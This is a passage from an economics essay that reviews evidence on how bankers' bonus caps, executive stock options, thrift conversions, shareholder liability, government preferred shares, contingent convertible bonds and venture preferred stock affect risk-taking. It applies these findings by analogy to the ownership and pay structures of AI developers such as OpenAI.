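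Banks also replaced bonuses with fixed pay below board level. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) used confidential pay records from six major UK banks for 2014 to 2019. Staff whose bonus exceeded 175 per cent of fixed pay, close to the 200 per cent limit, saw their fixed pay grow about 5 per cent more in the following year than colleagues whose bonuses were between 100 and 175 per cent. Their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly. The banks mostly raised allowances attached to a role, which they could adjust when someone changed roles.

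Only about 4 per cent of the staff came that close to the limit, so the extra fixed cost was small. But since 2011 EU rules had required banks to defer at least 40 per cent of bonuses for three to five years and to pay at least half in shares or similar instruments. UK banks could also reclaim bonuses after misconduct or losses. None of these rules apply to salaries and allowances, which are paid in cash. The cap therefore moved some pay out of bonuses, which had exposed bankers to the later results of their decisions.

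Banks also seem to have compensated bankers for waiting longer for their bonuses. In 2016 UK regulators raised the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior staff. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that this group's total pay rose more than their colleagues' pay, and that the banks roughly halved the small share of bonuses they had been deferring beyond the legal minimum. The regulators also gave the most senior managers new personal duties that year, but pay rose more even for staff who had longer deferral without the new duties.

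### Britain lifts the cap

The British government announced in September 2022 that it would abolish the cap on bankers' bonuses, and the regulators ended it on 31 October 2023. They explained in the FCA's *PS23/15* (2023) that the cap had led to growth in fixed pay, and that they wanted a larger part of pay to be subject to tools such as deferral.

*Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares UK banks with EU banks, which are still subject to the cap. It estimates that variable pay for top managers at UK banks rose by 32 per cent relative to the EU banks in 2024 and 2025, and fixed pay fell by 15 per cent. Total pay rose by 19 per cent, or about $2.5 million per manager. The ratio of variable to fixed pay rose about twice as much at the banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 as at the others, so almost ten years under the cap had not changed their preference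 for bonuses. The mix of pay changed little for less senior risk takers.

The two studies used many of the same kinds of risk measures, though they compared different banks.

| Measure | Cap introduced, 2014 (Wagner) | Cap lifted, 2022–23 (De Angelis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of insuring against the bank's default | Rose | No clear change |
| Beta | Rose | Rose |
| Volatility of the share price | No clear change | No clear change |
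| The bank's exposure to a wider crisis | Rose | Rose |
| The bank's contribution to a wider crisis | No clear change | No clear change |
| Shareholders' returns | No clear change | No clear change |

Banks' beta rose when the bonus cap was introduced and again when it was removed. One study's explanation is that higher salaries may have made cautious directors bolder in 2014. The other's is that larger bonuses may have encouraged British managers to take more market risk in particular, because they can offset this risk by trading in their own portfolios. Both explanations could be right, but it is at least as likely that other events moved the banks' shares.

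De Angelis and colleagues make this criticism of the 2014 evidence, showing that the average bonus at EU banks outside the UK was already well below 100 per cent of fixed pay, so the cap made little difference to most of them. But their own study has a similar weakness, because the 2022 announcement was part of a budget that caused turmoil in UK markets. Beta rose by about 0.3 after the announcement, when the cap still had a year to run, and was only about 0.2 above its original level after the cap ended. The researchers reasonably reply that default-insurance costs and share prices recovered within a few quarters while beta stayed high. But their share-price comparison includes only six UK banks, and they show that the result holds only if any later divergence between UK and EU banks was no more than a tenth as large as the biggest one before the announcement.

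UK banks also borrowed more relative to their assets, as they would if managers wanted more risk. But the cost of insuring against their default and the worst daily losses on their shares showed no clear change. Capital and liquidity rules, which are much stricter than before the 2008 crisis, limit the risks bankers can take however they are paid. Some risks may also take years to show. De Angelis and colleagues found weak signs that default-insurance costs began to rise in early 2025.

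### Executives' stock options

Boards may grant more stock options to bold chief executives or at companies with risky projects, so researchers have looked for events that changed either a company's risks or its executives' options for unrelated reasons.

As Roberto (2011) explains, *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) studied American companies after the federal government added certain chemicals to its list of known carcinogens. The affected companies suddenly faced a greater danger of large losses, regardless of how they paid their executives. Boards responded by reducing managers' exposure to the company's risk, but managers' total holdings of shares and options changed slowly over several years, so most managers faced the new danger with their old incentives.

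Managers whose holdings were less like options reduced risk more. They tended to cut borrowing and research spending, build up cash and buy companies in other lines of business. The variance of their companies' share returns also fell. The government's decision was unrelated to the managers, but they had not received their options at random, so those with many options may have been bolder to begin with.

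The study also measured risk to shareholders, not to the workers who handled the chemicals. Hoarding cash and cutting research make a company a safer investment but may not make its factories safer.

*Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) uses a change in accounting rules to test whether options encourage risk. Until 2005, American companies could usually grant options without counting their value as a cost in their accounts. The accounting standard FAS 123R ended that advantage from December of that year. It did not change what options were worth or what incentives they gave, but companies granted fewer of them. If options encourage risk, the companies that cut them back should have become more cautious, but Hayes and colleagues found no shift to safer corporate policies. Their results do not support the idea that companies use options to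 overcome managers' reluctance to take risks.

Other researchers found that some companies took less risk after the same accounting change. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, by Bakke and three colleagues (2016), examined how much oil and gas companies hedged, which means using contracts to protect themselves against price changes. Companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged far more after the change than similar companies that had not, and more than companies that had already been counting options as a cost. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, by Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, found that companies moved towards safer lines of business after the change.

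In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) estimate that giving a chief executive 10 per cent more new options raises the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent. Volatility of 40 per cent a year, for example, would rise to between 41.1 and 41.7 per cent. Their estimate relies on the timing of large increases in new options. Many companies grant options under plans lasting several years, whose terms partly determine when these increases arrive, so the timing depends much less on the company's prospects in that particular year.

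Shue and Townsend found that most of the increase in share volatility came from borrowing. Suppose a company's business has a volatility of 30 per cent and safe debt finances a quarter of it. Its shares then have a volatility of 40 per cent, because shareholders provide three-quarters of the money but bear all the variation. Raising debt to 27 or 28 per cent of the company's value would produce the whole effect that Shue and Townsend estimate, even if the company took on no riskier projects.

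Stock options may also make bigger bets worthwhile for chief executives. *Swinging for the fences* found that companies whose chief executives held more options invested more and had more extreme results, with big losses more common than big gains. But it did not use a natural experiment, so the pattern may have arisen because boards with risky strategies preferred to pay in options.

### Why the option studies disagree

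In the models of Carpenter and Ross, options can make a cautious manager more careful, especially once the share price is well above the strike price. Shue and Townsend studied new options with a strike price equal to the current share price, which gave them the best chance of finding an increase in risk-taking. Options that executives have held through years of rising prices behave more like shares.

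After the accounting change, companies that cut options tended to grant more shares instead, so Hayes and colleagues were largely studying a swap of options for shares. If the old options had made managers cautious by tying up their wealth, the new shares would have done the same, and the swap would have made little difference to risk.

Managers can also change some risks more easily than others. An oil company can fix the price of next year's output with a few contracts, and any large company can borrow more or keep more cash. Changing what a company invests in takes much longer. Studies of hedging and borrowing have therefore had a better chance of finding an effect than studies of investment. This difference cannot explain the whole disagreement, because another study of the accounting change, cited by De Angelis and colleagues, found that companies with reduced option pay cut their borrowing.

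The studies make it fairly likely that new options encourage some extra risk, mostly through a company's finances. The evidence that options determine which projects a company chooses is much weaker, and consists mainly of the cut in research spending that Gormley and colleagues found.

### From bankers to AI researchers

Employers who want to keep their staff will try to make up for a cap. OpenAI capped its staff's profit units, but it remained free to raise salaries or grant more units. A higher salary would have protected researchers against failure, as it did the bankers, and more units would have restored some of their potential gain. How cautious a cap makes staff therefore depends on their whole pay package.

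A cap that binds every employer may hold pay down more than a cap at one company. De Angelis and colleagues compared European banks with American ones after 2014 and found that pay per employee fell by about 10 per cent at UK banks and 19 per cent at EU banks. Part of the fall may have come from the banks shrinking, and the figures cover all staff, not only those under the cap. They suggest that the cap weakened competition for bankers and that lifting it revived that competition. This would also explain why UK banks' shares did not gain when the cap was lifted, and why their return on equity fell by about 2.6 percentage points relative to EU banks. An AI developer that caps only its own staff's pay does not weaken competition for them, since its rivals can still offer uncapped shares.

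A guaranteed return, like the one that private equity firms reportedly have in OpenAI's consulting business, protects investors much as a salary protects bank directors. The firms' attitude to risk matters less, however, because they do not control the consulting business, whereas the directors ran their banks.

Shue and Townsend's estimate applies best to a newly hired executive paid in options with a strike price equal to the current share price. OpenAI's staff have held ordinary shares since October 2025. Someone who joined years ago and holds shares worth many times their original value has a great deal to lose, and no strike price limits that loss as it would for an option holder.

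The estimated effect is also small compared with the difference in risk between the capability bet and the safety programme in the earlier example of three projects. If the effect stayed proportional, which is a large assumption, doubling an executive's new options would raise a share volatility of 40 per cent to between 51 and 57 per cent. The bet, an even chance of 600 or nothing, has a spread of outcomes more than four times as wide, relative to its average, as the programme's. Options of this kind might decide a close choice between the two, but would probably not make a manager who strongly preferred the programme take the bet.

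Bankers and oil executives can also adjust their risks in ways that AI researchers cannot. A banker can offset market risk by trading in a personal account, and an oil company can sell its output in advance. Nobody sells a contract that pays out when a particular training run fails. Staff with most of their wealth in one private developer would have to bear that risk themselves, which should make them more cautious about the developer's capability bets than the bank studies suggest.

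## Banks and indebted companies when owners' claims change

Banks also provide evidence about changes to owners' claims. Over the past 150 years, new laws and contracts have changed who owns banks, how much the owners can lose and which claims rank ahead of theirs. Because thousands of banks publish accounts, researchers have often been able to measure whether banks took more risk after these changes.

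### Thrifts that sold themselves to shareholders

The closest parallel to OpenAI's conversion comes from American thrifts, which are banks that take savings deposits and lend mostly for housing. Many were mutuals, which have no shareholders. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) explains that philanthropists founded the mutual savings banks of the 19th century to give working people a safe place for their money. Trustees who chose their own successors ran each bank. Depositors had a claim on the earnings, and on whatever was left if the bank closed, but they did not elect the board. Depositors in other mutuals did elect the board, though most didn't vote or signed their votes over to the managers.

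A mutual thrift could convert by selling shares to investors. It kept its business and supervisors, but it now had owners who could sell their stakes and who received everything left after depositors' claims.

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 100 and owes its depositors 95 (amounts in this section's examples are in millions of dollars). It could replace its safe mortgages with loans to property developers, which have equal odds of being worth 80 or 116, an average of 98. Shareholders have 5 now and would have either nothing or 21 after the switch, an average of 10.5. The federal deposit insurer, which repays depositors when a thrift cannot, would lose 15 half the time. If the thrift were a mutual, owned by its depositors, and had no deposit insurance, the depositors would reject the switch because they would get 98 on average instead of 100.

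For this reason, Esty (1997) predicted in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* that stock thrifts, which have shareholders, would take more risk than mutuals. A mutual's depositors hold both the fixed claim and the residual claim, while different people can hold them in a stock thrift. Deposit insurance weakens the argument, because it would guarantee a mutual's depositors their 95, and they would then receive 105.5 on average after the switch. But those depositors have little influence over the managers, who would receive none of the gain and would lose their jobs if the thrift failed. Balla and colleagues also attribute mutuals' caution mainly to their managers.

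Esty found that the profits of stock thrifts varied more than those of mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, Esty (1997) followed two thrifts from 1983 to 1988. They had been similar before 1983, but one converted and only then adopted a riskier financial strategy. It eventually failed, although its controlling shareholders had received significant payouts. Owners can therefore profit from a strategy that ruins their company if they take enough money out first.

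### The thrifts that chose to convert

The obvious objection is that thrifts chose whether to convert. A mutual could add to its capital only by keeping its profits, so managers who planned to expand quickly had the most to gain from selling shares. Some thrifts were also in trouble before they converted, and an insolvent thrift has little to lose, whoever owns it. According to Balla and colleagues, the regulator lacked the money to deal with all the insolvent thrifts of the 1980s and encouraged them to convert as a way to bring in new capital.

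*The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Risk-Taking Behavior*, a study of state-chartered savings banks, lists legal reforms from about the same time. One of them, the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982, widened the range of assets that savings institutions could buy and made it easier for mutuals to become stock companies. A thrift that converted in 1983 therefore had new investment powers as well as new owners, and either could explain a change in its risk-taking. Esty's comparison with mutuals in the same years deals with part of this problem, because the mutuals had also gained new powers. The timing in the case study helps too, but it does not rule out that managers already wanted to gamble and converted so that they could.

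According to Balla and colleagues' summary, Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar (1993) found that thrifts were riskier than mutuals if they had converted before 1980, when the rules restricted managers less after a conversion. This hints that the conditions attached to a conversion can limit its effect on risk. Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's conversion, but these concern control and safety decisions, not financial risk.

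Balla and colleagues tested the pattern again in the housing crash. Their sample contained 1,160 thrifts with assets below $10 billion at the end of 2006, including 743 mutuals. Over the next seven years, 2.3 per cent of the mutuals and 11.5 per cent of the stock thrifts failed. Part of the gap reflects other differences between the two groups, such as how much capital they held and how badly the crash hit their states. After adjusting for these, Balla and colleagues estimate that an average thrift had a 2.5 per cent chance of failing, which would have been 1.9 percentage points higher if every mutual had been a stock thrift.

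The adjusted figure probably understates the effect of ownership, because the calculation takes each thrift's 2006 loan mix as given. Construction and land development loans were the only type of lending that predicted failure. About a quarter of the thrifts with at least 20 per cent of their assets in these loans failed. Between 2001 and 2006 the loans grew as a share of assets at both kinds of thrift, but by about 1.8 percentage points less at mutuals. Mutuals also expanded more slowly and were less likely to use brokered deposits, which middlemen gather from savers seeking the highest interest rate.

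On a fourth measure, which compares a thrift's capital and earnings with how much those earnings vary, the mutuals' advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for the 221 of 1,344 thrifts that had left the sample before 2006. Most of these were stock thrifts that other banks had bought. Another selection problem remains, because thrifts that were still mutuals in 2001 had been free to convert for about 20 years and had decided against it. They may simply have had more cautious managers.

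Some mutuals sold only part of themselves. A 1987 law let a mutual put most of the thrift's shares in a holding company and sell the rest to outside investors. This is the thrift industry arrangement most like OpenAI's, although OpenAI's charity owns only about a quarter of the company and keeps control through special stock.

Balla and colleagues counted 67 of these hybrids at the end of 2006. The typical hybrid had less capital, more construction lending and faster growth than the typical mutual, but was more cautious than the typical stock thrift in all three respects. Only one of the 67 failed by 2013, but one more failure would have doubled the rate, so the rate is weak evidence of how safe they were. Their loans and growth, however, suggest that outside shareholders can shift an institution's behaviour even when they cannot outvote its original owners. Balla and colleagues suggest this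 may happen through pressure to pay dividends and through shares in the managers' pay.

The thrift evidence is most useful for one half of OpenAI's exchange, in which investors and staff received ordinary shares in place of limited financial incentives. It supports the prediction that they will want more risk. It does not bear on the other half, in which the charity lost its claim to everything above the caps, because no mutual's trustees had a claim like that.

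### Owners who could lose more than their stake

When a company fails, its shareholders normally lose only the value of their shares. Many bank owners and managers in the United States once stood to lose more, and legal changes reduced that exposure for some but not others.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Traditionally, a banker's creditors could take property that his wife had brought into the marriage. New laws protected her wealth, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts at risk depending on when they married.

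Banks whose managers had married after such a law had more debt relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. In the depression of 1873 to 1878 they lost more capital and more deposits. Bankers who married later were presumably younger, but age alone would not easily explain why the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen most. The delay in admitting losses is especially relevant to AI developers, because it suggests people who have less to lose may also be slower to report bad news.

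Shareholders were similarly exposed under a system called double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 towards the depositors' losses. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, said the rule was meant to keep owners from "engaging in hazardous operations".

The earlier company with three projects shows that a small extra liability might be enough to change an owner's choice. Its sole owner expected 300 from the capability bet, which fails half the time, and 275.5 from the safety programme, which fails one time in twenty. If the owner had to pay a further 55 after a failure, the bet would be worth 272.5 and the programme 272.75, so the owner would choose the programme. That payment is about a seventh of the 400 of harm a failure does to outsiders. The rule works because the money comes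 from the owner's other wealth and not from the failed company.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, some with double liability and some with ordinary limited liability. The rate of distress, which includes closures, emergency share sales and takeovers, was 29 per cent higher among banks with limited liability. Those banks were 20 per cent more likely to close permanently and 69 per cent more likely to be taken over, which was then a common fate for failing banks.

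Double liability brought in money only after a bank had failed, so any effect it had on failures must have come from changes in how owners, managers or depositors behaved. In 1928, banks with double liability and banks with limited liability had similar levels of debt and cash, so any extra risk must have been less visible, perhaps in the quality of their loans or in gambles they took after the first losses. Aldunate and colleagues also examined nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, to check that the states with limited liability hadn't simply suffered worse local slumps.

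Anderson, Barth and Choi reached a different conclusion in *“Skin in the Game,” Depositor Discipline, and Bank Risk Taking* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018). In New Jersey, national banks had double liability and state banks did not, but both held about the same cash and capital from 1926 to 1929. Between 1930 and 1932, the state banks lost 3.7 per cent of their deposits every six months, while the national banks lost 1.5 per cent. There was no such gap in New York, where both kinds of bank had double liability. The economists infer that depositors monitored banks less when they expected owners to cover part of their losses, which cancelled out the owners' greater caution.

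Aldunate and colleagues observed similar withdrawals but read them as a sign that banks with limited liability were in worse shape. They add that researchers can see withdrawals only at banks that stayed open. Their reading is more convincing because it also fits the failures. Findings in the wider literature are mixed. Grossman (2001) found in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* that double liability reduced risk but did not guarantee stability in widespread crises. In *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, Mitchener and Richardson (2013) link limited liability to heavier borrowing, but other researchers find no link or the opposite one.

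The disagreement about depositors matters less for AI developers. Depositors could respond to weaker protection by moving their money. Most of the people whom an AI accident might hurt have no money in the company to withdraw, so making owners liable would not make them monitor the company less.

### Preferred shares bought by the government

During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US Treasury invested $205 billion in banks through its Capital Purchase Program, mostly by buying preferred shares. Each purchase put a new claim ahead of the ordinary shareholders, as each round of capped investment at OpenAI did to the charity, which was entitled to whatever remained after investors were paid.

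*Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares banks that the government approved for its aid programme with similar applicants that it turned down. The approved banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within broad categories that regulators treat as equally risky. As a result, their official capital ratios improved while their share prices became more volatile and their default risk rose.

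Duchin and Sosyura's 2012 draft gives the sizes, all relative to the banks that the government had turned down:

| Measure | Change at approved banks |
|---|---|
| Approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest rate on loans | Up 23.1% |
| Holdings of riskier securities | Up 6.8% |
| Holdings of low-risk securities | Down 11.2% |
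| Ratio of capital to assets | Up 13.6% |
| Default risk | Up 21.4% |
| Beta | Up 11.9% |

The Treasury did not choose banks at random and may have approved those with more trouble ahead. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using only the variation in approvals predicted by a bank's local connections to members of the House finance committees, and the results were much the same.

The most important test of how claims shape risk uses banks that were approved for government money but never took it. These banks had no new preferred shareholders, yet their risk rose by about as much as that of banks that took the money. Risk also changed little when other banks repaid the government and escaped its oversight. The new layer of claims therefore explains little of the increase. A more likely explanation is that approval led a bank and its investors to expect a government rescue if it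 got into trouble again. The increase was larger at big banks, which have the best chance of a rescue.

An AI developer could gain a similar guarantee if its investors believed that a government or a large shareholder would never let it fail. The order of payment in its contracts would then be a poor guide to its appetite for risk. The study also shows that a regulator who checks compliance by broad categories can miss a shift towards risk within each category. Similarly, a developer could meet a rule on how much it spends on safety while favouring work that takes little time and catches few serious problems.

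### Bonds that absorb losses

After the crisis, regulators wanted banks to have debt that could absorb losses without a bailout. Banks responded by issuing contingent convertible bonds, known as CoCos, which turn into shares or lose their value when the bank's capital falls below a set trigger or a regulator decides that the bank can't survive otherwise. They issued 731 of them, worth $521 billion, between 2009 and 2015.

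The two versions give shareholders opposite incentives. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, owes 90 to depositors and ordinary lenders, and owes 5 on a CoCo, which leaves shareholders with 5. The CoCo triggers if that capital falls below 3. The managers can take a gamble that leaves the assets worth either 97 or 103 with equal odds.

| If capital falls below 3, the CoCo | Shareholders get at 97 | Shareholders get at 103 | Average |
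|---|---|---|---|
| stays as it is, like an ordinary bond | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| loses all its value | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| turns into 80% of the shares | 1.4 | 8 | 4.7 |
| turns into 20% of the shares | 5.6 | 8 | 6.8 |

With a write-off, a loss of 3 leaves the shareholders better off because it also cancels a debt of 5. The gamble therefore attracts them even though it adds nothing to the bank's average value. If the debt instead converts into 80 per cent of the shares, they avoid the gamble, but if it converts into only 20 per cent, they still gain from it. They are indifferent only if the CoCo holders receive five-sevenths of the shares, which are then worth exactly the 5 that the bank owed those holders.

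Berg and Kaserer (2015) used an option-pricing model to examine the conversion price of contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) issued by Lloyds, the British bank that sold the first CoCos in November 2009. They found that the terms gave the bank's shareholders a perverse incentive to take risks.

*CoCo issuance and bank fragility* (Avdjiev, Bogdanova and colleagues, 2020) examines how markets reacted when banks sold these bonds. It measures risk by the yearly cost of insuring the bank's ordinary debt against default, compared with the cost for other banks in the same region, over the 11 trading days ending on the date of the sale. In the paper's 2017 draft, this cost fell by about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average. It fell by 5.0 basis points for bonds that turn into shares and by 1.4 for bonds that the bank writes off, though the 1.4 fall could be chance.

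Both kinds of bond put an extra cushion beneath the bank's ordinary lenders, so both should have lowered the cost of insurance. Avdjiev and colleagues argue that the write-off version lowered it less because it also encourages shareholders to take more risk. This explanation is plausible, fits the example and is supported by share prices. Only write-off bonds with a high trigger, the best version for shareholders, raised share prices significantly. Bonds that relied entirely on a regulator's decision had no clear effect on the cost of insurance.

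These figures measure what investors expected. None of the CoCos in the sample had come close to its trigger by the end of 2015, so the study cannot show whether any bank changed its lending. The effects were also small, since even a fall of 5 basis points saves only $5 million a year on each $10 billion of debt. The first banks to issue CoCos were mostly large and well capitalised, while weak banks, which needed them most, were slower to issue them. Avdjiev and colleagues explain that in a weak bank, most of the benefit would go to its lenders while the shareholders paid for it.

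In venture capital and at OpenAI, investors' claims turned into ordinary shares after a success. A contingent convertible bond (CoCo) converts into shares after losses, when the conversion can take value from the people who chose the risk. Some CoCos are written off instead, and AI developers already have a rough equivalent of these in their computing contracts. If a supplier agrees to forgive part of the bill whenever a developer is in difficulty, the developer's shareholders gain, and a gamble that might fail becomes more attractive to them. If the supplier instead took a large block of shares in exchange for the unpaid bill, the gamble would lose that added attraction.

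### Future profits as a restraint

Owners of a healthy bank have a reason for caution that none of these contracts creates. A bank that survives will earn profits for years from its branches, customers and licence, and its owners lose those profits if it fails. Economists call the value of these future profits the bank's franchise value.

In the first example, the thrift's shareholders had 5 and could raise that to 10.5 on average by switching to risky loans. If survival is also worth 15 to them in future profits, they have 20 with the safe mortgages. Switching would leave them with either nothing or 36, an average of 18, so they will keep the mortgages. In this example, future profits worth more than 11 are enough to stop them from switching, even though the insurer would still bear most of the loss.

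Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks had become riskier because increased competition made their licences less valuable, leaving owners with less to protect. Deposit insurance had existed since the 1930s without causing many failures, because limits on competition had kept licences valuable. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on deposits too large for the insurance to cover, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

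By this reasoning, the leading AI developers should be very careful to protect their own survival. Buyers value OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars even though it loses money, so nearly all of that value comes from profits they expect it to earn later. If the company ceased to exist, its owners would lose the whole sum.

But franchise value protects outsiders only from risks that would also destroy the company. An accident that did billions of dollars of harm but left the developer in business would hardly reduce that value. A thrift that kept making ordinary mortgages usually kept its customers, but an AI developer that stays cautious while a rival makes a breakthrough may lose most of its future profits, as in the earlier race example. A holder with a low cap also has only a small part of the franchise to lose.

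### Companies close to bankruptcy

Banks are unusual companies, and risk-shifting ought to appear in other industries if the theory is right. The two best-known tests disagree.

Companies usually put off investment when the future is especially uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. Using 40 years of data, Eisdorfer (2008) found in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* that companies in financial distress invested more when uncertainty was high, and that the investments they made at such times created less value. Owners with little left to lose would behave this way, since uncertainty raises the value of their option on a recovery.

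Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied oil and gas producers, whose projects are easy to rank by risk because exploratory wells come up dry more often than wells in known fields. Gilje examined changes in debt burdens that the companies had not chosen and found that producers moved away from exploration as they approached financial distress. The shift was strongest at companies with more short-term debt, more bank borrowing and stricter loan covenants.

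Those last details help to reconcile the results. In the earlier example, a company owed a lender 100, and its owner preferred a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of returning 500 to a plan with a 90 per cent chance of returning 300, because the lender could not react. Now suppose the loan falls due just after the owner chooses, and a new lender will replace it only on terms that return 100 on average. If the owner chose the plan, the new lender requires a promised repayment of about 111, and the owner expects 170. If the owner chose the gamble, the new lender requires 200, and the owner expects 150. The owner therefore chooses the plan, because short-term debt makes the owner pay for the extra risk.

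Covenants have a similar effect if they let a bank step in as soon as the company's finances weaken. Once the covenants have failed, or if the debt has many years to run, the owners have time to gamble. Risk can therefore fall as a company approaches distress and rise once it is in distress. The two studies also differ because Eisdorfer measured how much companies invested and Gilje measured which wells they drilled. A company could invest heavily in its safer projects. Managers' fear of losing their jobs is another reason for restraint.

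OpenAI's capped investors had none of the protections that Gilje's lenders had. But OpenAI constantly needed new money, which works a little like short-term debt because each new round of investors can look at the company's recent choices before setting a price. Lenders offer worse terms when a company takes more risk, but buyers of uncapped shares may pay more. If they expect a bet on new capabilities to raise the company's average value, frequent fundraising will encourage that bet, even if it endangers other people.

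### Where the comparison with AI developers weakens

Deposit insurance is the largest difference between thrifts and AI developers. Insured depositors have no reason to demand higher interest from a reckless bank, so its owners can take more risk without paying more to borrow. In 1977 Robert Merton described the insurance as an option that the bank holds against the insurer, and such an option gains value with risk. AI developers raise money from investors who know they may lose it and can refuse to invest or ask for a lower price. Changes in owners' claims would therefore probably cause less risk-shifting onto financiers at an AI developer than at a thrift.

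The public is in a position somewhat like a bank insurer's, but it cannot charge the developer for the risk. Bank insurers collect premiums and can require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

Banks also have far more debt relative to their assets. In the thrift example, a 5 per cent fall in the value of the assets was enough to wipe out the shareholders, and real banks are not so different. The leading AI developers have raised most of their money by selling shares, so their market values would have to fall a very long way before the owners had nothing left. Their computing commitments mean a smaller fall would be enough, but it would still have to take them well below recent valuations. The gambles that nearly insolvent thrifts took in the 1980s are therefore a warning about how a developer in deep trouble might behave, but a much weaker guide to one that investors are eager to fund.

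The difference between mutual and stock thrifts appeared even though both followed the same rules and had supervisors who could examine their loans and close them. Balla and colleagues found that 7.2 per cent of thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which critics blamed for two of the largest collapses, failed, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others. Once they allowed for the thrifts' other characteristics, the supervisor made no clear difference, while ownership still did. AI developers have no supervisor with comparable powers over their finances, so a change in their owners' incentives may affect their behaviour more.

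Finally, a bank's losses are measured in money and appear in its accounts within a few years. Researchers could count the thrifts that failed and trace the failures to construction loans. Even so, the banks Duchin and Sosyura studied looked safer on the official ratios while becoming riskier. The harm from an AI system may fall on people far from the company, take many years to appear and have no agreed price. There are also too few leading AI developers to compare groups of them, as Balla and colleagues did with more than a thousand thrifts.

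## Venture-backed companies with layered shares

Startups resemble AI developers more closely than banks do. They have little debt and no insured depositors, and they raise money by selling the kind of preferred stock that Amazon bought from OpenAI in 2026. Researchers have read hundreds of startups' contracts and followed what happened to the companies.

### Three offers for the same company

When a company is sold, the holder of a standard venture share either takes its liquidation preference or converts to ordinary shares, whichever pays more. Suppose investors paid 60 for preferred stock that converts into 40 per cent of a startup, and the founders and staff hold the other 60 per cent as ordinary shares (amounts in this section's examples are in millions of dollars). The investors convert only if the price is above 150. When a buyer makes an offer, the board can accept it or carry on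 alone. If it carries on, the company is equally likely to end up worth nothing or 2.1 times the offer, which averages 5 per cent more than the offer.

| Offer | Investors, sale | Investors, carry on | Founders and staff, sale | Founders and staff, carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 33 |
| 100 | 60 | 42 | 40 | 63 |
| 400 | 160 | 168 | 240 | 252 |

At the two lower prices, the investors want the safe sale and the founders want to gamble. At 400, the investors would convert, so everyone in effect holds ordinary shares, and both sides do better on average by carrying on.

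The founders may want to gamble even when the odds are very poor. If a buyer offers 60, and carrying on has a one in ten chance of making the company worth 100 and otherwise leaves it worth nothing, then carrying on is worth only 10 on average. But the founders expect 4 from carrying on and nothing from the sale.

Around the conversion price, the two sides swap positions, and the investors prefer to carry on while the founders prefer to sell. Suppose the offer is 150 and carrying on will leave the company worth either 100 or 200. The investors get 60 from the sale and an average of 70 from carrying on, because their preference protects them if the company ends up worth 100. The founders get 90 from the sale and an average of 80 from carrying on. Preferred stock therefore makes its holders cautious when the preference takes up most of the sale price, but it can make them bolder than the founders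 when the company is worth about the conversion price.

Participating stock, which pays both the preference and a share of the remainder, extends the conflict to higher prices. With uncapped participation, the investors in the example would get 196 from a sale at 400 and an average of 186 from continuing, so they would prefer to sell even though the company is doing well. Automatic conversion at a listing gives investors another reason to prefer a sale. They would get 60 from a sale at 100, but 40 from a listing at 100 that forced them to convert.

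### The sale of Trados

A lawsuit over Trados, a maker of translation software, left a detailed record of this conflict. The judge's opinion, *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), describes how the company sold preferred stock to venture capital firms from 2000. Its revenue grew from $13.9 million in 2000 to $24.8 million in 2003, but this was too slow for its backers. One director, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told his colleagues in 2003 to expect a "return [of] capital at best". He testified that his time was better spent on something new that might become the next Google.

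In July 2004 the board rejected a $40 million offer from SDL, a competitor. It hired a new chief executive and adopted a plan that gave managers a percentage of any sale price before the shareholders received anything. The plan deducted from this payment whatever the managers received as shareholders, so they had little reason to care how much the ordinary shares would receive. The directors had noted that the large preference might otherwise leave managers with too little incentive to pursue a sale.

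SDL bought Trados for $60 million in July 2005. The preferred holders had a preference of $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the ordinary shareholders without the managers' plan. The managers received $7.8 million under their plan, the preferred holders received $52.2 million and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. Business had improved by then, with a record profit of $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2004. The chief executive had also drawn up a plan to reach $50 million in revenue by 2007, which he recalled the board discussing for fifteen minutes.

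An investor with about 5 per cent of the ordinary shares sued. Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest and that they had not followed a fair process. But he ruled for the directors because he concluded that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale. According to *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, he reasoned that Trados could probably have kept going without new money but had no realistic chance of escaping the "gravitational pull" of the preference, which grew by 8 per cent a year in unpaid dividends.

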